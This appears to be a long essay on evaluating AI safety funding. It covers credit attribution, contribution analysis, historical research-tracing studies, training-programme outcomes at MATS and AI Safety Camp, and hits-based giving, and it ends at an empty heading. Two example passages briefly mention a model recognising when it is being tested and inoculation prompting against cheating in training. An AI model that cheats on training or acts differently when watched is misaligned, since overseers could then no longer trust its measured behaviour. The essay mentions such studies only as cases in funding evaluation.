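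## How can a result be credited to a programme when many people contributed to it?

Once an evaluator has decided that a piece of safety research was useful, someone will ask who deserves credit for it. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise when it was being tested, for example, it drew on years of earlier research into models' internal workings, much of it by people at other organisations with other funders.

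People who ask about credit may want to know a programme's counterfactual effect, meaning what would not have happened without it, or its contribution, meaning the part it played in what did happen. The two can be very different. A funder that pays for a whole project has contributed to the results, even if its counterfactual effect is zero because somebody else was ready to pay.

### Two funders and one project

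Suppose a project produces a result worth 100 points, and funders A and B each pay half the cost, though either would have paid the full cost if the other had refused. Without A, the result would still have been worth 100 points, so A's counterfactual effect is 100 − 100 = 0, and B's is zero for the same reason.

In the second case, neither funder can pay more than half, and half the money produces no result. Without A there is no result, so A's effect is 100 − 0 = 100. B's effect is also 100, so the two effects add up to 200.

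Both claims in the second case are correct, but a counterfactual effect describes one funder at a time, so adding the effects together is a mistake. The zeros in the first case are also correct, but if both funders act on them at once, the project gets no money.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint result into shares that do add up. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the result grows when it joins. Then average over every possible order. With two funders there are two orders:

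A's share = ½ × (result with A alone − result with nobody) + ½ × (result with both − result with B alone)

First case: ½ × (100 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 100) = 50

Second case: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 0) = 50

| | Either funder would pay alone | The project needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Result without A | 100 | 0 |
| A's counterfactual effect | 0 | 100 |
| Both funders' effects added together | 0 | 200 |
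| A's Shapley value | 50 | 50 |

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) prefers the Shapley value to counterfactual impact as a way to assign credit, and gives an example in which it leads to a better decision. If Alice and Bob fund the same thing, the world gains 15 units and each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If they fund separate things, the world gains 20, but each has a counterfactual impact of only 10. Donors who maximise their own counterfactual impact will therefore choose the option that does less good. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so donors who maximise it will choose the better option. The essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" when people cooperate.

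Choosing grants by Shapley value can still lead a funder to a worse result. Suppose funder A can afford one grant. One project is worth 3 points, and funder B will almost certainly pay for it if A doesn't. Another is worth 1 point and has no other possible funder. A's Shapley value is 1.5 for the first project and 1 for the second, so A would choose the first. The total would then be 3 points instead of 4, unless B found an equally good use for the money it saved.

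The equal split doesn't show whether a project would survive without a grant, which is what a funder most needs to know before renewing it. In the table, the first project would lose nothing if A left and the second would fail, yet A's Shapley value is 50 in both. Alice and Bob had a different problem, since each treated the other's choice as fixed when they could have talked. Funders who compare plans before deciding can ask what would change if they moved their money together, which gives the right answer in all of these examples.

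Shapley values also depend on who counts as a contributor, even when the project itself stays the same. If the evaluator adds the research team, without which the project could not happen, each funder's share in the second case falls from a half to a third. In the first case, each funder's share falls from a half to a sixth, and the team gets two thirds. The calculation also needs a value for every possible combination of contributors, and the sixteen backers of the Alignment Project could combine in 65,536 ways.

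A funder seldom knows whether somebody else would have paid for a project. If it puts the chance at 70% and the project is worth 100, its grant has an expected effect of 30, plus the value of whatever the other funder does with the money it saved. The funder can improve this guess by asking applicants where else they applied and later asking those funders what they would have done.

### Following a method from a paper to a developer

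An evaluator with only one paper and one developer to study has no comparison group. The evaluator John Mayne devised contribution analysis for situations like this. In his view, as summarised by BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, a programme made a difference if it was a necessary part of a package of factors that together were enough to produce the result. By that standard, funder A contributed even in the first case, because the actual project used A's half of the money.

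Inoculation prompting, in which researchers ask a model to cheat during training so that it cheats less unasked, can serve as an example. Suppose a developer announces that it now trains its models this way, and the funder of the paper by Wichers and colleagues wants to know whether that paper was the reason. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, sets out six steps, which would go roughly like this:

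1. **Set out the question.** "Did the paper make AI safer?" is too broad. "Did it lead this developer to adopt the technique?" is something an evaluator can investigate. The evaluator and the funder also agree at this point on what evidence would convince them.
2. **Write down the theory of change and the risks to it.** Somebody at the developer read the paper, tried the technique, got good results and persuaded the people in charge of training. Other explanations go on the list too, such as the other 2025 study of the technique, or the developer's own staff thinking of it first.
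3. **Gather the evidence that already exists.** This includes publication dates, citations and whatever the developer has written about its training.
4. **Assemble the story and attack it.** The evaluator marks which links have evidence behind them and which are guesses, and asks a sceptic to read the result.
5. **Look for more evidence where the story is weakest.** Here that probably means interviewing the engineers and asking to see internal documents.
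6. **Revise the story.** It may get stronger, or the evaluator may conclude that the other study mattered more.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* presents the steps as a loop, in which the evaluator revises the story and then returns to the theory of change or to another round of criticism. According to On Think Tanks' *Contribution analysis by John Mayne* (2010), the method is meant both to verify the theory of change and to account for other influences. The second part is easier to neglect, but without it a funder could tell a plausible story about almost any paper that came out before a developer did something similar.

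Process tracing helps an evaluator decide how much each piece of evidence is worth. As with milestones, that depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. Process tracing distinguishes four kinds of test:

| Test | Evidence in this case | If the claim passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The developer's staff shared the paper online | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
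| Hoop | The developer first used the technique after a draft of the paper was available | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | An internal proposal cites the paper and uses its rule for choosing instructions | Nearly proved | Slightly less likely |
| Doubly decisive | A complete and reliable log gives the source of every training technique, and names the paper | Proved, and rival explanations ruled out | Ruled out |

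If the rule in the third row appears only in this paper, a developer that followed the rule probably got it from this paper rather than the other study. Details like this are often better evidence of influence than a citation, which somebody may have added after the decision.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 40% chance that the paper led to the adoption. The dates must fit if the claim is true, and might fit 60% of the time if it is false, so finding that they fit raises the estimate only to 53%. An internal proposal like the one in the table might turn up in 30% of cases if the claim is true, since many teams write little down, but in only 2% if it is false. Finding one would raise the estimate from 53% to 94%, while searching without finding one would lower it only to 44%.

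BetterEvaluation warns that doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, is rarely available in practice. AI developers also keep most of their records private. Interviews held two years after a developer adopts a technique depend on memory, and the engineers may want to flatter an outside group they like or claim the idea for themselves. Recording where the technique came from on the day it is adopted would take much less work, and funders could ask the developers they work with to do this.

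Even 94% confidence that the paper led to the adoption leaves the counterfactual open. Without the paper, the developer might have learned the technique from the other study. Without the grant, Wichers and colleagues might have written the paper anyway. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer would otherwise have missed the technique, and a 50% chance that the paper needed the grant. If the two are independent, the chance that the grant made the difference is:

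0.94 × 0.20 × 0.50 ≈ 9%

The funder could fairly report that research it paid for had very probably changed a developer's practice, but not that the change probably depended on its money. The 9% leaves out any benefit from getting the technique sooner.

### A funder's review of its own grant

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* is a rare published attempt to work out what one AI safety grant changed. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, held a competition for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 to the prize money. Its staff looked back on the grant after the projects had run for a year and a half.

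FLI funded 37 projects. About eight of them were below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant, so the grant most plausibly made these eight possible. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure about the eight, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller. The number is at least plausible, since many of the projects received about $60,000 a year for three years, and at that rate Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 would fund six or seven.

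FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the competition, and 87 workshops that its grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy reasoned that the competition would have gone ahead without its funding, and concluded that its marginal effect on benefits to the wider field was "probably relatively small". This is a much smaller claim than taking credit for all the papers and workshops.

Six of the eight projects that had nearly missed out succeeded, but the review has no matching figure for the other 29. If about three quarters of those also went well, the experts' ranking was a poor predictor of which projects would do well, and there might have been more good proposals further down the list. If nearly all of them went well, the cutoff was probably in a sensible place. The outcomes of proposals just below the new cutoff would also have helped FLI judge this.

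The funder contributed more than money. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was then one of its scientific advisers and sat on the competition's review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. The funder's staff believed, without being certain, that the ten would have been rejected in the first round without his support, so they thought it reasonable to credit the four grants mostly to their own involvement.

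That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a panel member can change who gets the money without increasing the amount. If the four projects took money that would have gone to four others, Amodei's effect was the difference in quality between the two groups, and nobody knows how the others would have turned out. Some of the four may also have been among the eight below the line, so adding the two numbers could count those projects twice.

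The wider effects were harder to trace. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, had argued for putting language like FLI's into a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). An NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of an open letter FLI had published, and the staff didn't know whether the competition had anything to do with the contact. They also thought that a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, might be related to the interest around the competition, but they had no specific evidence for this. In process-tracing terms, the DARPA programme was a straw in the wind at best. The NSF evidence was more specific, but it supported the letter's influence at least as much as the competition's.

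The staff were reviewing their own decision, and FLI read the page before publication. Still, the staff were open about several doubts, including a worry that some researchers were relabelling existing work as safety research. Howie Lempel, the main contact during the competition, thought the benefits of taking part were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the substantial time he had spent.

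### How far back should credit go?

Open Philanthropy asked only what had followed from one grant. An evaluator can also start with a success and trace it back to the research behind it, but then has to decide how far back to go. Three large American studies did this in the 1960s and 1970s and reached very different conclusions about the value of basic research.

The US Department of Defense ran the first such study. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers analysed 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft. They looked for science and technology that each system's predecessor had lacked, and interviewed people until they had traced each idea to its source. They counted each new idea, together with the work that first tested it,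 as one "event". They generally went back to about 1945 for technology and as far as 1935 for science. Of the 710 events they documented, 91% were technology and 9% were science.

The NSF, which funds much basic research, then sponsored a study known as TRACES. IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968) traced five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). It followed some of them back to the 1850s. About 70% of the events it identified were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge rather than for an application.

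In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of medicine in the journal *Science*. They began with ten advances in treating heart and lung disease and looked for the earlier articles that had been essential to them. They judged that 62% of these articles reported basic research, but that only 41% reported work that was not clinically oriented when it was done. Some basic research evidently had a medical purpose, so the share of credit given to "pure" science depended on whether they classified the articles by the kind of work or by its aim.

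| Study | Starting point | How far back | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | About 1945, or 1935 for science | 9% of events were science |
| TRACES | Five civilian innovations | As far as the 1850s | About 70% of events were non-mission research |
| Comroe and Dripps | Ten medical advances | No fixed limit | 62% of essential articles were basic research |

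How far back a study looks affects which research it credits. In Hindsight's data, research aimed at a specific problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study that goes back about 20 years will miss much of the undirected research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted this, and wrote that undirected science had been of "immense value" on a scale of 50 years or more. It added that a count of how often the systems relied on Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law would far exceed the number of recent events.

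But the window can't explain the whole gap. In TRACES, about 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If the study had excluded events that old, 21 of the 70 non-mission events in every 100 would remain, along with about 19 of the other 30, assuming those were all spread over time like the mission-oriented ones. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to about 53%, still far above 9%.

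Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what the two studies traced. Hindsight compared new weapons with older ones that did the same job, and improving an existing design mostly takes engineering. TRACES studied inventions that were new in kind. It also stopped counting when the innovation appeared, whereas Hindsight included work done while a system was in development. For the Minuteman II missile, about 60% of the events came after development had started. The studies also categorised work differently. Hindsight counted the development of a new material as technology, while some of TRACES's researchers might have called the same work non-mission research.

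Hindsight's 9% is also a share of events, not of value. Its teams gave every event in a system the same weight, because each depended on the others. A transistor would have done little for a missile's guidance computer if the other components had still been large and leaky. This is the same as the case of the two funders who were both necessary, but with a hundred or so contributors. Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 article on the study, *Project Hindsight*, likewise attributed the improvements largely to the combined effect of many innovations. Only 10% of those innovations had existed when the earlier system was designed. The study was also meant to produce an index of the value of research per dollar, but never did, because improvements could not simply be added together and the same advance often served several systems.

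Hindsight also found that its sponsor, the Department of Defense, had directly paid for 85% of the events, although the department had provided only about $10 billion of the roughly $16 billion that the country spent on such research between 1945 and 1963. The department took this as evidence that it could not rely on others to do the research it needed. It may be right, but a funder that starts from its own products and traces the research behind them is likely to find research that it funded itself. Neither TRACES nor Hindsight traced failures, so neither could estimate how often a given kind of research produces useful results.

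Hindsight's short window does make sense for a department deciding what to fund next, which needs to know what new research would add to the knowledge it already has. Newton contributed to every missile, but no budget decision in the 1960s could change whether he had done his work. It would be a mistake, though, to use the same window to decide whether to keep paying for research that normally takes longer than that to have any effect.

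AI safety funders could easily undervalue slow research by looking back only a few years. Suppose a funder starts from the methods that developers use today and counts only the research from the past three years that led to them. Red-teaming and monitoring will probably do well, and agent foundations will probably score close to zero. The funder would learn something about which research had been useful quickly, but almost nothing about whether agent foundations will be useful in ten years.

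## Do training programmes add researchers the field would not otherwise have?

Most of a training programme's graduates can end up working in AI safety without the programme having added anyone to the field. Organisers pick keen, able applicants, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. Evaluators call this a selection effect, meaning a difference in results that comes from who was chosen rather than what the programme did for them. Some programmes probably do add researchers, but the published evidence is mostly surveys of participants.

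### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers to the field into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor. Its organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 for an outside assessment, which Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin published in 2024. Arb disclosed that both of its directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton did the investigation independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. The results also include Leech as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced.

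The assessors looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. The assessors then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

They also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of about 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

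Holton and Yagudin estimated a rate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. To calculate a cost, they assumed 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. The table applies the same calculation to the other rates.

| Who counts as an added researcher | Rate | Cost each on the small budget | Cost each on the large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who first published after the camp (21 of 101) | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
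| Survey respondents who called it pivotal (4 of 24) | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Top of the assessors' range | 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| People who plausibly changed course (8 of 101) | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Bottom of the assessors' range | 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| The same four, if the camp affected no non-respondents (4 of 249) | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The assessors' range of $6,000 to $60,000 is wide more because of the budget, which varies fivefold, than because of the rate, which varies twofold. The rate came from earlier camps, so it would have been better to pair it with what those camps actually cost.

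The 7.9% is the most sensible of these rates, but it is based on eight people, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 4% to 15%. It may also be too high, because the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, and someone with no research record might have joined the field without it. The rate could instead be too low if the filter removed real successes, such as a machine learning researcher who would otherwise have stayed in ordinary machine learning. Holton had expected nearly everyone to be on their way into the field already, and was surprised to find any clear examples of changed careers.

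The assessors estimated that a year's grant for someone retraining in AI safety costs about $53,000. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but many of its graduates need more training before anyone hires them. One described going from the camp to two rounds of the MATS fellowship and then to a research grant, so the full cost of training that researcher includes the fellowship and the grant as well as the camp.

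If the camp and MATS each counted this person as one added researcher, the field would seem to have gained two. This could easily happen, because many people attend more than one programme. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other. Both programmes could also claim Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni, and one respondent to a MATS survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Both programmes may have been necessary, but adding up their claims would count Apollo twice.

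### What MATS alumni say

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment or control, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field are probably less inclined to fill in its surveys, so the true share is more likely to be below 78% than above it.

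In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS did not report the two answers separately, although "possibly" could mean a much lower chance than "probably", such as 10%. When asked about speed, 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Some of these respondents may also be among the 78%.

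MATS ran another alumni survey in 2025, with 123 respondents from cohorts going back to the first. They most often named better research or technical skill as a benefit (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter most and that people name skills less often. That holds only if one adds the other categories together, because skill has the highest count of any single category. MATS warns that keen and successful alumni are more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

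Respondents' own accounts of what a programme did for them are useful for finding out how it might help and which cases deserve a closer look. The claim about Apollo is specific enough to check, for instance by asking its other founders and first funders what they would have done. But respondents can only guess how their careers would have gone without the programme, and many like the people asking, which may lead them to give it too much credit.

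In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come to MATS without a stipend. This shows that they were highly motivated, but not that they would have entered the field without the programme. They may still have needed a mentor, and they may have been willing to work unpaid because they had no comparable alternative.

The high placement rates that programmes advertise also don't show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. MATS tells applicants that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Clay found a rate of about 80% across the nine fellowships, but counted only people who had listed the fellowship on LinkedIn and used no formal definition of working in AI safety. Even if these figures are accurate, the programmes' effect could be anywhere from nothing to very large. Clay also estimated that about 30 of the alumni, or 4.5%, worked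 at leading AI developers outside their safety teams. People who think those companies are making AI more dangerous might subtract these alumni from the total.

### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited what 17 training programmes had published about their results. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and declares no stake in any of the programmes. An AI model did the initial search, and Thomas-Walters checked each figure against the live page.

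| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 |

AI safety training programmes have received at least $70 million. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but does not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety or security, but gives this figure only in recruitment posts. Thomas-Walters thinks that the best-funded programmes tend to share the fewest details, and points to AI Safety Camp, which has a small budget and published an outside assessment in full.

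Ryan Kidd of MATS offered a different explanation in the discussion that followed. The camp had trouble raising money, which gave it a reason to commission an assessment, while better-funded programmes had no such reason. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. The audit therefore covers only what the public can check, and funders may know more. But outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished work included a comparison group, and other programmes can't learn from it.

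The audit has already prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and wasn't among the 17, to publish an assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

These programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Thomas-Walters suggests using those records to compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Economists have studied science grants in much the same way.

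The method is called regression discontinuity. Let X be an applicant's score and c the cutoff for an offer. Let Y be 1 if the person works full-time on AI safety 18 months later and 0 if not. The estimated effect, τ, is:

τ = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

E[Y | X = x] is the share of applicants with score x who end up in the field. An analyst estimates this share at the cutoff twice, once from the trend among accepted applicants and once from the trend among rejected ones, and takes the difference. If the estimates are 55% and 40%, the effect is 15 percentage points. Applicants with higher scores may well be more likely to enter the field across the whole scale. The method allows for this because it measures only the sudden jump at the cutoff, where offers begin.

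The jump measures the programme's effect only if the share entering the field would have changed smoothly across the cutoff had nobody received an offer, and also had everybody received one. This assumption would fail if organisers raised their favourites' scores above the cutoff after reading the applications, or if they helped only the best rejected applicants to find something else. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) describes the basic design as having one continuous score, one cutoff and perfect compliance, which means that everyone with an offer accepts and nobody without one takes part. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) explains that an analyst can still estimate the effect of an offer if some people decline.

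Thomas-Walters argues that scores near the cutoff are close to random and that the method needs them to be, but it would also work with perfectly accurate scores. Noisy scores help more in a simpler study that just compares the two groups' averages, because they make the groups more alike to begin with.

Real admissions can be far from the basic design, as they are at MATS. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 programme, and roughly the top 600 by score reached the last stage, where individual mentors ranked the applicants to their own research streams. MATS then made about 120 offers. The score cutoff around 600th place is a true cutoff, but applicants who pass it gain only a chance of a place. If those just above it have a 10% chance of an offer, and the fellowship raises a person's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, the jump at the cutoff will be only 2 percentage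 points. The final offers have no common cutoff, so an analyst would have to compare each mentor's last choice with the next person on that mentor's list, and exclude or adjust for anyone who later came off the waiting list.

Rejected applicants may also join a different fellowship. The comparison would then measure what MATS adds to a field with many other programmes, which is what a funder of MATS needs to know, but it would understate the programmes' combined effect.

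### How many applicants would a study need?

Suppose 40% of near-miss applicants enter the field anyway. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) sets out the standard calculation for comparing two groups. With n people in each group, the smallest gap that a study would detect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, is roughly:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ n)

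With 100 people in each group, a study could reliably detect an effect only if the programme raised the share by at least about 19 percentage points, from 40% to 59%. If the true effect were 10 points, which would be a very good result for a short course, the study would miss it about 70% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, the smallest detectable effect falls to about 6 points.

Regression discontinuity needs more people than this, because the analyst has to estimate a value at the edge of each group. If scores are evenly spread and the analyst fits a straight line to each group, the estimate at the end of each line has four times the variance of a simple average of the same people. The smallest detectable gap therefore doubles.

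| People on each side | Plain comparison of two groups | Regression discontinuity, simple case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 39 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 17 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 12 points |

Political scientists have had the same problem. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) calls the design "unusually demanding" in sample size. Only 22% of the 64 analyses it covers had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 10 points in this example.

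No single AI safety programme is large enough. A hundred accepted applicants would be most of a MATS cohort, including many who were nowhere near the cutoff, and LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 people at a time. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling data across programmes or comparing accepted and near-miss applicants directly. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If every programme shared data on the quarter of its fellows nearest the cutoff, there would be 500 to 600 people on each side. That is enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one, and the result would be an average over very different programmes.

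Several years of data would help, as would an outcome measure more detailed than yes or no. Most outcomes are public, on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, but the analyst has to search equally hard for every applicant. If rejected applicants are harder to trace and the analyst counts the missing ones as having left the field, the programme will look better than it is. Programmes would also need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way.

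### The objections from MATS and others

Kidd's main objection was that the study might measure the wrong thing. MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, and it picks the strongest applicants, many of whom would eventually enter the field anyway. If AI is only a few years from matching the best human researchers, an extra year of a good researcher's work is worth a lot, even if that person would have joined the field later.

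This is a good reason to measure a different outcome, but analysts would still need a comparison. Thomas-Walters replied that they could easily observe how long applicants take to get their first job in the field, and compare those who were accepted with those who were rejected. They would need to compare the groups at more than one date. Suppose 60% of fellows and 40% of near-miss applicants are in the field after 18 months, and 65% of both groups are after four years. The early result alone would suggest that the programme adds people, and the later one that it does nothing, but together they show that it gets people into the field sooner.

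Others in the discussion doubted that applicants near the cutoff matter much. Someone who works with ML4Good said that its bootcamps are mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A study comparing the 15th- and 16th-ranked applicants would leave those three out. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference for those near the cutoff.

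Both sides are guessing, and either could be right. If one fellow will do as much good as 50 ordinary researchers, and the programme raises that person's chance of joining the field by only 5 percentage points, it adds the equivalent of 2.5 researchers. Raising the chances of 20 ordinary fellows by 10 points each adds the equivalent of two. Regression discontinuity can't settle this, because its result applies only at the admission cutoff. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) makes this limit explicit. The method would help a funder decide whether MATS should take 130 fellows instead of 120, but not whether MATS should exist. For the few exceptional fellows, an evaluator could trace each career in detail, using the methods for following a paper to a developer.

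One commenter with a background in global health wanted stronger evidence and suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. A lottery would remove most doubts about selection and avoid the problem of estimating effects near the admissions cutoff. Kidd objected that every cohort counts if only a few years are left, and that slightly worse fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing whom they work with. The results would also take 6 to 18 months to appear. Others worried that a lottery would be unfair to a top applicant who lost the draw. But if applicants knew about it in advance and it were limited to those the selectors couldn't tell apart, it seems no less fair than a very noisy ranking.

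Small sample size weakens the case for a single lottery more than any of these objections. If MATS filled its last 20 places by lottery from 40 applicants, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 43 percentage points between those admitted and those turned away. Even a lottery for all 120 places among the best 240 applicants could detect only a gap of about 18 points, and mentors could no longer choose their fellows. Repeating the small lottery over ten cohorts would reduce the detectable gap to about 14 points and disturb each cohort very little, but at two or three cohorts a year it would take several years.

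Thomas-Walters replied that Kidd's urgency is a reason to do a retrospective study. Such a study uses decisions that mentors have already made, so it fully avoids the objection that mentors would have to accept fellows they didn't want and cohorts would get worse. However, as the commenter from global health pointed out, a programme could run the study privately and publish only a flattering result. That would be harder if the programme publicly announced beforehand which outcomes it would measure and how it would analyse them, and if someone recorded each applicant's career without knowing who got in.

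### Would the employer have hired someone as good?

Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not show whether a programme had added a researcher to the field or only changed who got a job. Suppose a fellow gets a research job they would not have got without the programme. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good, the field gains little unless the other candidate also finds a useful place in it. Thomas-Walters found no evidence on this from any of the 17 programmes. The closest was a remark by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that 15 of its headhunting placements involved candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

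A placement adds a researcher only if the fellow would not otherwise have got the job and the employer would have found nobody as good. If the chances of these are 40% and 25%, and the two are independent, the chance that the placement added a researcher is about 10%.

The answer depends largely on what the field is short of. Żurek's review suggests that it mainly lacks senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build organisations. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* likewise argues that most programmes select and train researchers although other roles are more neglected. If so, an extra junior researcher often takes a job that another would have filled. Holton and Yagudin also argued that new researchers do little for a field that can't afford to pay them. That was a bigger worry in 2024 than it is now, after two years of rapid growth in funding.

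MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and describes hiring in the field as "hyper-selective". Employers may be turning away many people who would have done the job well, in which case one more candidate changes little. Or they may be leaving jobs empty because almost nobody is good enough, in which case a programme that produces someone who is adds nearly the whole value of the job. The interviews also suggest that AI automation is raising the bar for human researchers, which makes the number of people trained a less reliable guide to how many the field can use.

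Employers could provide much of the missing evidence. They know how long each job stayed open, how often they had to advertise it again and who came second. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. Employers could also estimate how much searching the programme saved them. A fellowship that identified good people but taught them nothing would still be useful to a small organisation with 500 applications to read.

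## How should a funder judge a set of risky grants, and how much should it spend on finding out?

A funder can trace what one grant did for a research method or a career, but it also has to judge its grants as a set. Judging the set is harder when many of the grants are long shots, because most may fail even if the funder chose well.

Coefficient Giving calls its approach hits-based giving, which means funding risky projects and expecting a few large successes to justify many failures. In *Hits-Based Giving*, the funder compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It considers them equally promising because both would prevent 500 deaths on average. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it was already open to projects with more than a 90% chance of failure. It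 cited past successes such as the early research behind the contraceptive pill, but acknowledged that nobody knew how many similar projects had failed. An online proposal, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study to find out.

The share of grants that succeed is a poor measure of how much good a set of risky grants does. Suppose one funder makes 100 grants, of which 80 succeed and do 1 unit of good each. Another makes 100 grants, of which only five succeed, but those do 40 units each. The second funder has done two and a half times as much good, despite its lower success rate.

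Counting major successes is more relevant, but it takes a lot of grants. If each grant has a 5% chance of becoming a hit, and the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance that a set of 23 contains no hits is:

0.95²³ ≈ 31%

| Chance that a grant becomes a hit | No hits in 23 grants | No hits in 100 grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 13% |
| 5% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9% | Under 0.01% |

Suppose an evaluator thinks a funder's hit rate is equally likely to be 5% or 2%. Finding no hits among 23 grants should raise the evaluator's probability for the 2% rate from 50% to only 67%. Finding none among 100 should raise it to about 96%. These figures assume that the grants are independent. If all 23 relied on the same idea, such as sparse autoencoders, they might all fail together, and the chance of no hits could be as high as 95% even if the hit rate were 5%.

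A funder could excuse any run of failures by calling its grants "hits-based", unless something limits that excuse. It can set a limit by writing down how many hits it expects and what would count as a hit. Coefficient Giving says it turns down projects when it isn't sure what success would look like, so its staff should be able to write this down.

Venture capitalists also rely on a few big winners, but a company that fails can't cost its shareholders more than they put in. A participant in the discussion of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay that applies venture capital ideas to charity, objected that a grant can leave the world worse off, for example by intensifying competition between AI developers. When Coefficient Giving advertised for new grantmakers in 2026, a commenter said that its grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public account of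 what went wrong. Whether that grant did harm depends on how OpenAI would have developed without it, which is hard to know. But one very harmful grant could outweigh several successful ones, so an evaluator has to look for the worst grants as well as the best.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

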